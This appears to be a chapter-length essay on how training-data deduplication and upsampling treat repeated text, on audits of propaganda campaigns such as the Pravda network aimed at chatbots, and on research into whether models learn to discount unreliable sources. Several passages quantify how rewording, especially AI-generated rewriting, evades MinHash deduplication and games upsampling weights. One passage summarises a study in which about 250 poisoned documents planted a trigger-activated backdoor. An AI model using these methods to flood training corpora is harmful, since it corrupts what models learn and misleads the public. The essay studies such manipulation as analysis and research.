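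## Whether repeated text gains weight in training

Posting a message thousands of times may not give it more weight in training, because developers usually delete near-identical documents first. This would reduce 500 copies of a letter to one. But some developers then train the model on the remaining copy several times because the letter had so many duplicates, and a poster can avoid the deletion by rewording each copy.

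Most duplicates have ordinary causes unrelated to campaigns. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open model, lists some of them: boilerplate that can appear millions of times, good articles that many users repost, and pages that a crawler saves again on later visits. Reflection, an AI company, started with 245 billion web pages for the model it describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and removing exact duplicates left 97 billion.

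Developers deduplicate training data for technical reasons, not to be fair to authors. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a later model in the same family, explains that deduplication makes a model less likely to memorise text, keeps test questions out of the training data, and lets developers choose how often each document appears.

### How programs find near-duplicates

A program can easily find exact duplicates by computing a short code from each document's text, because identical texts have identical codes. But changing a single comma changes the code, so developers also search for texts that are nearly the same. Removing these near-duplicates cut Reflection's English web text from 101 trillion tokens to 47 trillion.

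The usual method is MinHash. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) used it in *FineWeb2* to build a corpus in more than 1,000 languages from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Their program splits every document into overlapping sequences of five words. The hospice nurse's 900-word post has 896 of these, starting with words 1 to 5 and then words 2 to 6. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of different sequences that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

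Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take too long, so the program reduces each one to a short signature. It uses a fixed rule to turn every sequence in a document into a random-looking number, and keeps only the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability s, because every sequence in the pair is equally likely to produce the smallest number, and the two numbers match only if both documents contain that sequence.

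The program repeats this with 112 different rules, arranged in 14 groups of eight. If two documents match on all eight numbers in at least one group, it treats them as duplicates. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 92% for a similarity of 0.8 and 5% for a similarity of 0.5.

Finally, the program groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C look rather different.

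Developers have different rules for which copy to keep. The K2-V2 team prefers documents from curated collections to ordinary web pages, and recent documents to older ones. If the versions of Turchin's letter are similar enough to fall into one cluster, the preference for recent documents would suit him, because he asked AI to trust the latest version.

They also differ in how widely they search. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) notes that developers most often deduplicated each source separately, which leaves any overlap between sources in place. A developer who took web pages from one collection and GitHub files from another could easily have kept both copies of Preston Byrne's open letter.

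### Why reworded text survives

MinHash compares wording, not meaning. Suppose someone replaces every fiftieth word of a long letter. Each new word changes the five sequences that contain it, so 90% of the original sequences survive. The similarity is 0.9 / 1.1 = 0.82, and the program has about a 96% chance of matching the new letter with the old one. Replacing every twentieth word lowers the similarity to 0.6 and the chance of a match to 21%. Replacing every tenth word lowers the chance to 0.2%.

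Longer sequences are even easier to disrupt. SlimPajama's deduplication used 13-word sequences and treated documents as duplicates at a similarity of 0.8. One new word changes 13 sequences, so replacing every hundredth word lowers the similarity to 0.77. The K2-V2 team also uses 13-word sequences.

Chaining works against someone who posts ten thousand light edits of one letter, because the program has many chances to link them. An AI system that rewrites the letter from scratch each time largely avoids this. If two versions have a similarity of 0.1, the chance that the FineWeb2 program matches them is about one in seven million. Ten thousand such versions form about 50 million pairs, and the program would match about seven of them.

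Deduplication can therefore go wrong in two opposite ways. It keeps 500 reworded versions of one resident's post, but deletes all but one copy of a petition that 500 residents each pasted on their own page. If a thousand nurses describe their dying patients in their own words, all of their posts survive, as they should, but the program can't distinguish them from a thousand versions that one person made with a rewriting tool.

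Some programs compare meaning instead, although *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) describes MinHash as the standard approach at large scale. Comparing meaning might catch the rewriting tool's output, but it might also delete most of what the nurses wrote.

### Putting repetition back

Deleting every duplicate doesn't always produce a better model. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) deduplicated each Common Crawl snapshot separately, then tested several ways of removing the duplicates that remained across snapshots. One method, keeping only one document per web address, cut 20 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion. None of the methods improved the results, so the final corpus kept the remaining duplicates.

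In a corpus like this one, deduplication reduces 500 copies in the same snapshot to one, but a page that stays online can appear once for every snapshot that includes it. If the nurse's post stays up for ten years, it may get more weight than a campaign whose pages disappear after a month.

According to Penedo and colleagues, one possible reason further deduplication can hurt is that removing copies of good pages gives relatively more weight to pages nobody copied, many of which are junk. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025) makes the more general point that developers can get a better dataset from the same token budget by choosing how many times each document appears.

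Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all snapshots but recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates. They then applied their usual quality filters, which look for signs such as repeated lines, missing punctuation and odd word lengths, and calculated the percentage of documents removed at each cluster size. They took a low removal rate as a sign that documents with that number of copies tend to be good.

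The cluster size with the lowest removal rate got a weight of 10, so the model would see those documents ten times. Cluster sizes with a removal rate above the overall rate got a weight of 1, and the rest fell in between. In French and most of the other languages checked, the filters removed an unusually large share of the pages with no duplicates and of the pages with a great many. So web text that has been copied a moderate amount tends to be better than text that is unique or very heavily copied.

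To measure the benefit, they trained models with 1.46 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. They tested the models on reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The table shows how many points each step added in six languages.

| Language | Deduplication | Upsampling by duplicate count |
|---|---|---|
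| Arabic | +0.4 | +1.0 |
| Chinese | +0.6 | +1.8 |
| French | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| Russian | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Thai | −0.1 | +1.2 |
| Turkish | +1.1 | +1.4 |

In five of the six languages, restoring some repetition helped more than removing it had. However, quality filters determined how often pages were repeated, so the gain may come from showing the model better pages rather than from repetition. The tests also don't cover public opinion, so a model could get better at reading comprehension while its picture of what people think gets worse.

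TxT360, the corpus behind K2-V2, uses simpler weights chosen by hand. According to Penedo and colleagues, documents with 2 to 5 duplicates appear 3 times, those with up to 100 appear 5 times, those with up to 1,000 appear 8 times, and those with more than 1,000 appear 10 times. They object that this favours the most heavily copied documents, which they found were generally worse. They add that the same thresholds wouldn't suit a smaller corpus, where clusters of duplicates are smaller.

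*K2-V2* itself contains evidence for the first objection. It reports that small clusters typically came from a document that someone kept updating, such as a staff list, while clusters of 1,000 or more usually held disclaimers or terms and conditions. *K2-V2* concedes that duplication is "only an indirect indicator of quality" but still uses it to decide what to upsample.

The town clerk's 502 letters about the mayor, 500 of them from one hostile resident, show how much the choice of weights matters.

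| Treatment | Times the model sees a hostile letter | Hostile share of letters |
|---|---|---|
| No deduplication | 500 | 99.6% |
| Deduplication only | 1 | 33% |
| TxT360's weights | 8 | 80% |
| FineWeb2's weights | 1 to 10 | 33% to 83% |
| Any of these, if she fully rewords every copy | 500 | 99.6% |

Upsampling by duplicate count can bring back much of the bias that deduplication removed. Even a million identical copies would count as no more than ten, but a poster can get around this limit by combining rewording with copying. If the hostile resident wrote 500 different versions and put each one on three websites, each version would form its own small cluster. Under TxT360's weights, the model would train on 1,500 hostile letters.

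Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, used weights of this kind to train French-English models with up to 24 billion parameters. They took their English web text from TxT360, where deduplication had removed 80% of the text, and applied FineWeb2's weights to it. The weights were an imperfect match for this text, because FineWeb2 contains no English and Penedo and colleagues say the right weights depend on the dataset.

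Vinagre and colleagues adapted the idea for a corpus of European Portuguese. They increase the weights with cluster size but cap them for very large clusters, which tend to be spam or boilerplate. They store the weights alongside the documents, so anyone training on the corpus can choose whether to use them.

The documents come from the Portuguese Web Archive, which saves some news sites daily and the general web quarterly. Deduplication within each of the archive's collections cut 731 million documents to 148 million, largely because the archive had saved the same content repeatedly. A large cluster of duplicates may therefore show only that the archive visited a page often. Weights based on cluster size could favour news sites, whether or not anyone else repeated what they published.

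Reflection's recent method uses quality scores, not duplicate counts, to decide how often to show English web text in training. The company sorts the text into 20 tiers by quality score, keeps the top nine, and shows better text more often, up to about twice. Reflection estimates that this makes training about 10% more efficient than showing all the retained text equally often. Someone who posts identical copies gains nothing under this method, but well-written rewordings could still be included, and the best of them would be shown about twice.

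### Signals that one poster can fake

A decision about how much to deduplicate can also be an unstated decision about how much weight to give repeated text. In *xGen-small Technical Report*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out that many developers stop deduplicating partway, leaving enough near-copies to give common documents extra weight. This can improve test scores, and the paper's experiments suggest that frequently repeated documents are often better. But it makes it hard to tell later how much of the improvement came from repetition.

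Nijkamp and colleagues instead record how many times each document occurs, how many domains (separate websites) it appears on, and how many Common Crawl snapshots contain it. They keep these counts separate so they can consider each one when deciding what to upsample. They also keep several versions from each cluster, so a model can train on different wordings of a repeated text.

The number of occurrences is the easiest to inflate. The number of domains is harder to inflate from a single site. A Spiralist who pastes a manifesto into 50 Reddit forums adds 50 occurrences but only one domain. Domains are cheap to register, though, so a company with a few hundred websites could make its message look widespread.

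Counting snapshots offers some protection against short campaigns, because the pages have to stay online and the crawler has to keep finding them. *K2-V2* similarly recommends the number of years a document persists as a simple but effective sign of quality. A patient company or state could still pass this test. The test also favours institutions over people whose blogs disappear when they stop paying for hosting.

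These numbers are more useful together. A text with 10,000 occurrences on three domains in a single snapshot looks like a campaign, while one with 60 occurrences on 50 domains over eight years looks more like an essay that people enjoy sharing. But a standard privacy notice could also appear on many domains for years.

None of the three numbers helps against thorough rewording. If the program doesn't recognise 500 versions of a campaign letter as related, it records each one as a separate document that occurs once, on one domain, just as it would if 500 people had each written their own letter.

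### What copies do to a model

The best-known measurements of how repeated text affects a model date from 2022, when models were much smaller. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel counted how often models reproduced sequences from their training data. Models reproduced a sequence that appeared 10 times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. If the same pattern held everywhere between 1 and 10 copies, the rate of reproduction would rise with the cube of the number of copies, since 10³ = 1,000.

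Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues found a slower rise in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave models the beginning of a training text and checked whether the models continued it word for word. For texts with 2 to 900 copies, the share that models could complete rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Going from 2 copies to 4 therefore raised the share about as much as going from 450 to 900.

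The two results are compatible because Kandpal and colleagues counted how often a text came up when a model wrote freely, while Carlini and colleagues counted how many texts a model could complete when prompted. Both studies measured recitation, and a model that can recite the hostile letter hasn't necessarily inferred that the town dislikes its mayor.

Rewording a claim may affect what a model learns more than copying it does. The Pangolin experiment by Berglund and colleagues worked only when they trained the model on many different wordings of the claim that Pangolin answers in German. If claims about people work the same way, deduplication removes copies but leaves the reworded versions that have more effect.

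An experiment with invented chatbots may not support that conclusion. A direct test would train one model on 500 copies of a claim about public opinion and another on 500 rewordings of it, then ask both how many people hold the opinion. There doesn't seem to be a published test like this.

### Number or share

A small set of documents can sometimes change a model's behaviour even when the training corpus is much larger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents could teach a model a narrow behaviour that appeared only when a particular phrase triggered it, while 100 documents were not enough. The same 250 worked for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest model, they made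 up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Ordinary text didn't train the model to respond to the trigger phrase in any other way, but many other documents affect what a model predicts about humanity. The result therefore doesn't mean that 250 letters could change those predictions.

A simplified formula shows why this matters. Suppose that a model's view of a subject depends on the share of relevant documents that support a claim. If someone adds a documents in favour of the claim and the corpus already has b documents against it, that share is

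a / (a + b)

For a phrase that nobody else uses, b is 0, so the share is 100% whatever the size of the corpus. If someone adds 250 documents claiming that most dying people don't want company, and 100,000 other documents suggest they do, the share is 0.25%. If the corpus then grows twentyfold and the number of opposing documents grows with it, the share falls to about 0.01%.

If this formula is roughly right, both number and share matter. A model needs enough examples to learn something, which could be why 100 documents failed, and those examples must also make up a large enough share of the text on the subject. Souly and colleagues chose a behaviour on which the training data contained almost nothing else, so their experiments barely tested the second requirement. The formula is only a rough guide because models also apply what they learn about one subject to others.

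Souly and colleagues tested only a few behaviours, and they leave open whether more complex ones would need more data. When they continued training on ordinary text, one of the triggered behaviours gradually weakened. They didn't test whether the behaviours learned in pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

The effect of repetition may depend on what a model is learning. An obscure fact has little competing text, so a few documents might be enough to teach it. The effect on general conduct is harder to judge because Tice and colleagues tested text that made up about 1% of the corpus without varying the size of the corpus. Beliefs about people usually face the most competing text, which suggests that a text's share of the corpus matters more for them, but this is a guess.

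To test whether the effect of added documents depends on their number or their share of the corpus, researchers could train models on two corpora, one 20 times the size of the other. They would add the same number of documents to each, then repeat the experiment with 20 times as many in the larger one. The same number should have the same effect in both corpora if number matters, but the larger corpus should need 20 times as many if share matters. They could run this for an unfamiliar phrase, an obscure fact and a common belief. For the belief, they could ask each model to predict the result of a real survey and measure how much the added documents changed its prediction.

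If the number of documents matters more than their share of the training data, a volunteer or a hoaxer who writes a thousand letters could have as much influence on a huge model as on a small one. If share matters more, the same influence takes more text as the corpus grows, and fewer people can produce enough. Companies and states already pay to post in bulk without knowing which is true.

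## What mass-posting campaigns have achieved

The largest known campaign that may be aimed at AI models is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it published more than 3.6 million articles on about 150 domains in 2024. In *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, describes the sites as aggregators that repost other people's material and links them to an IT company in occupied Crimea.

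Hardly anyone reads the network's sites or Telegram channels. The Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reports that one of the English-language sites averages 955 visitors a month and that the network's 67 Telegram channels average 43 followers each. By comparison, the Russian state broadcaster RT gets more than 14.4 million visits a month, according to DW.

The network's purpose is less certain than its output. Publishing 10,000 articles a day makes little sense for so few people, so researchers looked for another audience. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) concluded that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) went further, stating that NewsGuard, a company that rates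 news sites, had confirmed this aim. It quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that pushing their narratives could "change worldwide AI". His statement doesn't establish that the network's operators share the idea.

Other motives are possible. *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* (DFRLab) describes the network as a way around sanctions on banned outlets. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A total of 3.6 million articles would look impressive in a budget request even if no model learned from them.

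The intent is better documented for the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under Western sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), they set out plans to influence chatbots as well as people, including a German project of about 200,000 web pages. The agency also built at least three imitations of Wikipedia, which a hosting provider later blocked. The documents don't show that any chatbot changed its answers.

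### Two audits of the Pravda network

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that a Russian fake news network had spread, putting each claim to each chatbot in three ways. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.5% of the 450 answers, identified it as disinformation in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

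The audit showed that chatbots sometimes repeat claims the network publishes, but it couldn't show that the network was the cause. The sites repost material from Russian media and Telegram channels, so a chatbot could have found the same claims elsewhere, and nobody can test how chatbots would answer if the network didn't exist. Sadeghi and Blachez also asked only about known falsehoods, so 33.5% isn't the error rate an ordinary user would see.

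Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit on April 22, 2025, and published it that October in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and from Bern, and repeated each question four times per chatbot in each city:

4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 repetitions × 13 questions = 416 answers

Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Another three covered well-known claims that major media had debunked, and another five matched details so obscure that nobody had debunked them.

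Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Just four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers but hardly ever cited the network. Almost all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which usually treated the claim with caution. Counting links is therefore a poor way to measure the network's influence.

Linking to a Pravda site can still do harm when the answer doesn't support the claim. Of the 30 answers that did this, only one explicitly called the site a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which treats a site that reposts material as a firsthand source.

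### Where little else has been written

Alyukov and colleagues think the links appeared because of data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mostly poor sources and uses them. In their audit, all 34 links came in answers to narrow questions, with 14 in answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in answers to their own. Questions about the three well-known claims produced no links. They argue that if flooding the web had worked, the links would have appeared in answers to every kind of question.

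This test can't distinguish a successful flood from a data void without one as cleanly as the study suggests. If a claim's influence depends on its share of the text about its subject, a flood should work only where there is little other text, so both explanations predict the pattern the study found. Scarce coverage explains why a topic is vulnerable, but someone still has to write the false article.

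They accept that a campaign could target such topics, but doubt that this one does, because the network reposts pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. This is a good argument about intent, but it matters less for the effect, because a network that reposts everything will fill many voids by accident.

The audit's 416 answers came from only 13 questions, with 32 answers per question, and three of the four chatbots contradicted themselves on a repeated question only 3% or 4% of the time. For conclusions about which topics are vulnerable, the effective sample size is therefore much closer to 13 than to 416. The same applies to NewsGuard's 450 answers about 15 claims.

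In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used an automated system to write 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on ordinary news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collect nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers matched the propaganda, even when the question was about a story the Kremlin was promoting, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models did give the Kremlin's perspective, they challenged it more than half the time.

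For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, deliberately tested a worst case by choosing topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly mention. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers, though often with a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

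One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mistral sometimes answered that it had, which GDI says is false. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Journalists rarely report that a village has not fallen, so the only articles on the subject claimed that it had. The same selection bias leaves indifferent people out of the letters to AI.

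The table compares the four audits.

| Audit | What the questions covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from the Pravda network | 33.5% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, most of them obscure | 5% supported it |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Under 10% matched the propaganda |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, 20–34% presented it as true |

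The choice of topic can't explain all of these differences, because Alyukov and colleagues also asked mostly obscure questions yet found little support for the claims. The researchers tested different models at different times, and they disagreed about what counts as repeating a claim. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers as repeating a claim even when they had flagged it as disinformation, and of not publishing its full list of questions. Greene and Shapiro have the best estimate of how often models repeat the claims across a broad range of questions about the war. GDI's figures are more useful for someone who has just read a strange rumour and wants to check it.

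Unlike the numbers above, a July 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. It used 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time and left a false story completely unchallenged less often than search engines did. A search engine was counted as doing so when every relevant link on its first page repeated the story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots or the search engines.

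### One source behind 437 links

Demos, a British think tank, studied a campaign by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the US have sanctioned it. Demos took 50 of the foundation's stories, including one claiming that Ukraine was turning dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five AI models about them in English, German and French.

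Demos shared its results first with Euronews, which published them in Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. Demos found that 16.6% of answers endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model Demos tested and had never offered it in ChatGPT. Mistral replied that Demos had used its raw model instead of its finished assistant. The percentages may therefore not apply to the chatbots most people use.

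Carl Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, adds in *AI Manipulation* (2026) that the models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, on sites that reinforced each other. Those links amount to one source on whether Ukraine does this to its dead. A model that counted each link as a separate source would make the mistake Goldman warned about with the guru and his followers.

In 2026 the volunteer moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators said that companies selling these products were posing as ordinary users so that chatbots would pick up their posts. The moderators could see the posts but not what chatbots did with them, so their account is evidence that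 companies are trying to influence chatbots, not that they have succeeded.

Three Cornell University researchers tested whether such posts could work. They found that AI research agents cited user-written sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia in about half of all queries. In a simulation, adding one promotional sentence to a Reddit comment made an agent recommend a restaurant near Austin. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* explains that the researchers altered what the agents retrieved instead of posting on the live site, which they considered unethical. The simulation therefore didn't test whether moderators would have deleted the comment before an agent retrieved it. Reddit says it has two decades of experience removing manipulated content, and that these tactics can backfire when users notice them.

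The ban on r/biohackers stopped the companies from posting about peptides, but it also stopped people who had taken them from describing what happened. This reduced amplification bias but increased selection bias. If other forums do the same, chatbots will have fewer honest accounts of the subjects on which companies most want to post dishonest ones.

### From the archive into the model

The chatbots in these audits could generally search the web, so the results mostly concern retrieval. To study training, DFRLab looked for propaganda in Common Crawl and then in a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

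That is a steep rise to a small number. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release of about two billion pages, their share would be

40,000 / 2,000,000,000 = 0.002%

DFRLab expects mass-posting campaigns to "almost certainly skew" future models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. That seems too confident for the war in Ukraine as a whole, because so much else has been written about it. The prediction is more plausible for obscure stories like those Alyukov and colleagues asked about. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a behaviour in a model, but those documents had almost no competing text.

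DFRLab couldn't check whether any model had learned from the Pravda pages. It used Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta without post-training, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab instead tested whether the model could continue older propaganda articles when given their openings.

The model reproduced the rest of a January 2023 RT article almost word for word. The article promoted a false story about American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. DFRLab thinks the repeated archiving is the likely reason the model could reproduce it, though copies on other websites could have contributed. The test shows that the article passed Meta's filters and was in the training data. It doesn't show that the model's answers to questions would present the story as true,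 since a model can reproduce a text without repeating its claims in other answers.

A second Russian operation, Doppelgänger, had far more pages but less demonstrated effect. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from its main news site during 2023, but DFRLab couldn't get Meta's model to reproduce any of the site's content. Meta may have filtered the pages out, or the model may have seen each article too few times to memorise it. In the second case, the model could still have absorbed the general message, which this kind of test would not detect.

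The Chinese operation Glassbridge failed partly by accident. Common Crawl had saved many of its pages, but the ones DFRLab checked contained no article text because of how the sites were built. Press releases on the same sites were readable, and the model could reproduce one from a Chinese state broadcaster almost perfectly.

The best evidence that a state can influence models through training comes from text written mainly for people. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Nature, 2026) searched a large open corpus for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in the corpus. Among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

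They then gave an older Llama model additional pretraining on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models show a similar tilt. Nine annotators compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons.

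The 6,400 documents probably had more effect than they would have in an ordinary corpus, because the model read them together and at the end of its training. The comparison of languages can't isolate the cause either, since Chinese and English text differ in many other ways. But Waight and colleagues found the same pattern across 37 countries, with models more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Unlike the Pravda network, such governments can stop their critics from publishing replies as well as fill the record with their own text, so they create selection and amplification bias at once.

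### Why some campaigns got through

Campaigns can get quick results through retrieval, but companies can quickly undo them. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. A product change can also make chatbots more vulnerable without any new posting. In August 2025 NewsGuard found that chatbots with web search had stopped declining its questions and had become more likely to repeat falsehoods during breaking news, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Text that a model has learned in training is harder to remove, but it is also harder for a campaign to get its text into the training data. A crawler has to save the text in readable form, which didn't happen with the Glassbridge articles that DFRLab checked. The text then has to pass the developer's filters, which may have stopped Doppelgänger.

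On either route, a campaign's effect depends on what else has been written about the subject. Lawfare reports that when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which journalists had covered in many languages, all but DeepSeek identified it as a Russian atrocity. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, repeated China's official position. A campaign would need an enormous amount of text to compete with the coverage of Bucha, but a single article might be enough to influence what chatbots say about Volnoye.

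Filters work best on campaigns that somebody has already identified. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers remove every page from the Pravda network's known domains before training. This excludes millions of articles, however they are worded, but not text on other sites that repeats them. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab found Wikipedia pages and X Community Notes that cite the network as a source, and a filter that checks only web addresses would keep those.

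GDI may have found the same problem with retrieval. It blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches and compared 34 answers with and without the block. The number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 to 1, but the number that agreed with the false claim barely changed (10 against 13). GDI cautions that 34 answers are too few to show a difference. If a larger test gave the same result, it would mean that blocking a campaign's websites removes the links but not the claim, because other people have already repeated it.

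## Whether a model can recognise a source and discount it

Developers' filters will miss some campaign text, but that text would do less harm if the model gave less weight to poor sources. A model could learn to do this during training, by learning that some kinds of text are a bad guide to what other text contains. After training, it could also reason about a source, as the town clerk does when he notices that 500 letters are in the same handwriting.

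A finished model has no list of the documents that shaped its impression of a subject. A text's fame isn't a safe guide to how often it appeared in training either. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) compares how often 747 sentences from well-known books appeared in two large training corpora, and finds a rank correlation of only 0.15 between the counts. A sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in one corpus and about ten times in the other. A sentence from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in the first and fourteen in the second.

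### Learning from a source's record

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested whether a model could learn which of two news sources to follow. They invented two outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions, a fixed proportion of which agreed with TechNews. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the other 20, for which it had seen only the two conflicting descriptions.

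When the unattributed text had always agreed with TechNews, the model gave TechNews's description 98% of the time. The figure was 100% when they had agreed in 90% of cases, and 92% when they had agreed in 75%. When each outlet had been right half the time, it was 60%. However, the model only had to recall a description, and early tests of whether it would act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

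A source's track record can also change how much a model learns from new text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked a made-up name to a famous person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with the "reliable" string always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the "unreliable" string never did.

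The researchers then trained the model on statements about new names, with no questions or answers to check them against. It made more use of the statements that began with the reliable string. The difference was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

In one variant, the strings correctly indicated whether a statement was true 95% of the time instead of always. The model then learned more from false statements marked with the reliable string than from true statements marked with the unreliable one. A campaign could exploit this by publishing accurate news for years and lying only about the few subjects it cares about.

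Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the effect comes from how training adjusts parameters. If a statement agrees with the questions about the same name, an adjustment that improves the model's predictions of one tends to improve its predictions of the other. New statements that begin with the same string may then produce similarly helpful adjustments. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

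The researchers also checked whether the model had kept a record of where it learned each name. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to identify which string had introduced a name. The classifier failed in the main version of the experiment but succeeded when the words of each statement came in a different order. A model may therefore discount a source while learning from it, yet keep no record of that source to use when someone later asks why it believes something.

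### Newspaper style and the majority

Most web pages don't begin with a string that marks their reliability. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) points out that developers usually pretrain models on text without metadata such as web addresses, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, measured how much a text's style affects which of two conflicting facts a model favours. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting sets of facts: birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied and employer. They put one set in five biographies written in one style, such as newspaper style, and the other set in five written in another, such as social media style. After training a model on all the biographies, they checked which version of each fact it gave a higher probability.

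LLaMA-2-7B favoured the newspaper version over the social media version in 60.7% of comparisons, and Pythia-6.9B did so in 77.3%, where 50% would mean no preference. LLaMA-2-7B's rate ranged from 52.5% for employers to 77.6% for birth dates. It also favoured newspapers over novels (63.9%) and correct spelling over poor spelling (59.5%), but it had almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. Asking about the facts in the style of a novel made little difference. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

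A preference for newspaper style protects a corpus from careless posts, but it does little against a campaign, because an AI system can easily put any claim into that style. The preference also makes selection bias worse. A farmer who left school at twelve and spells badly is already less likely to publish anything, and if he does, a model may learn less from his account than from a press release.

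To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues started some biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. They divided the newspapers into two groups and added unattributed biographies that agreed with one group or the other. When each group had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. As support for one group grew, it increasingly favoured that group's claims about people for whom there was no supporting text. It could also learn to distinguish early issues of one newspaper from later ones by whether the volume number was above 1,000.

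The same method worked on the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support, and it reversed when nine biographies supported novels for every one that supported newspapers. The source's position in a document may also matter. When the researchers moved the newspaper's name to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups. A model may therefore be less able to recognise who wrote a web page if the name is at the bottom rather than the top.

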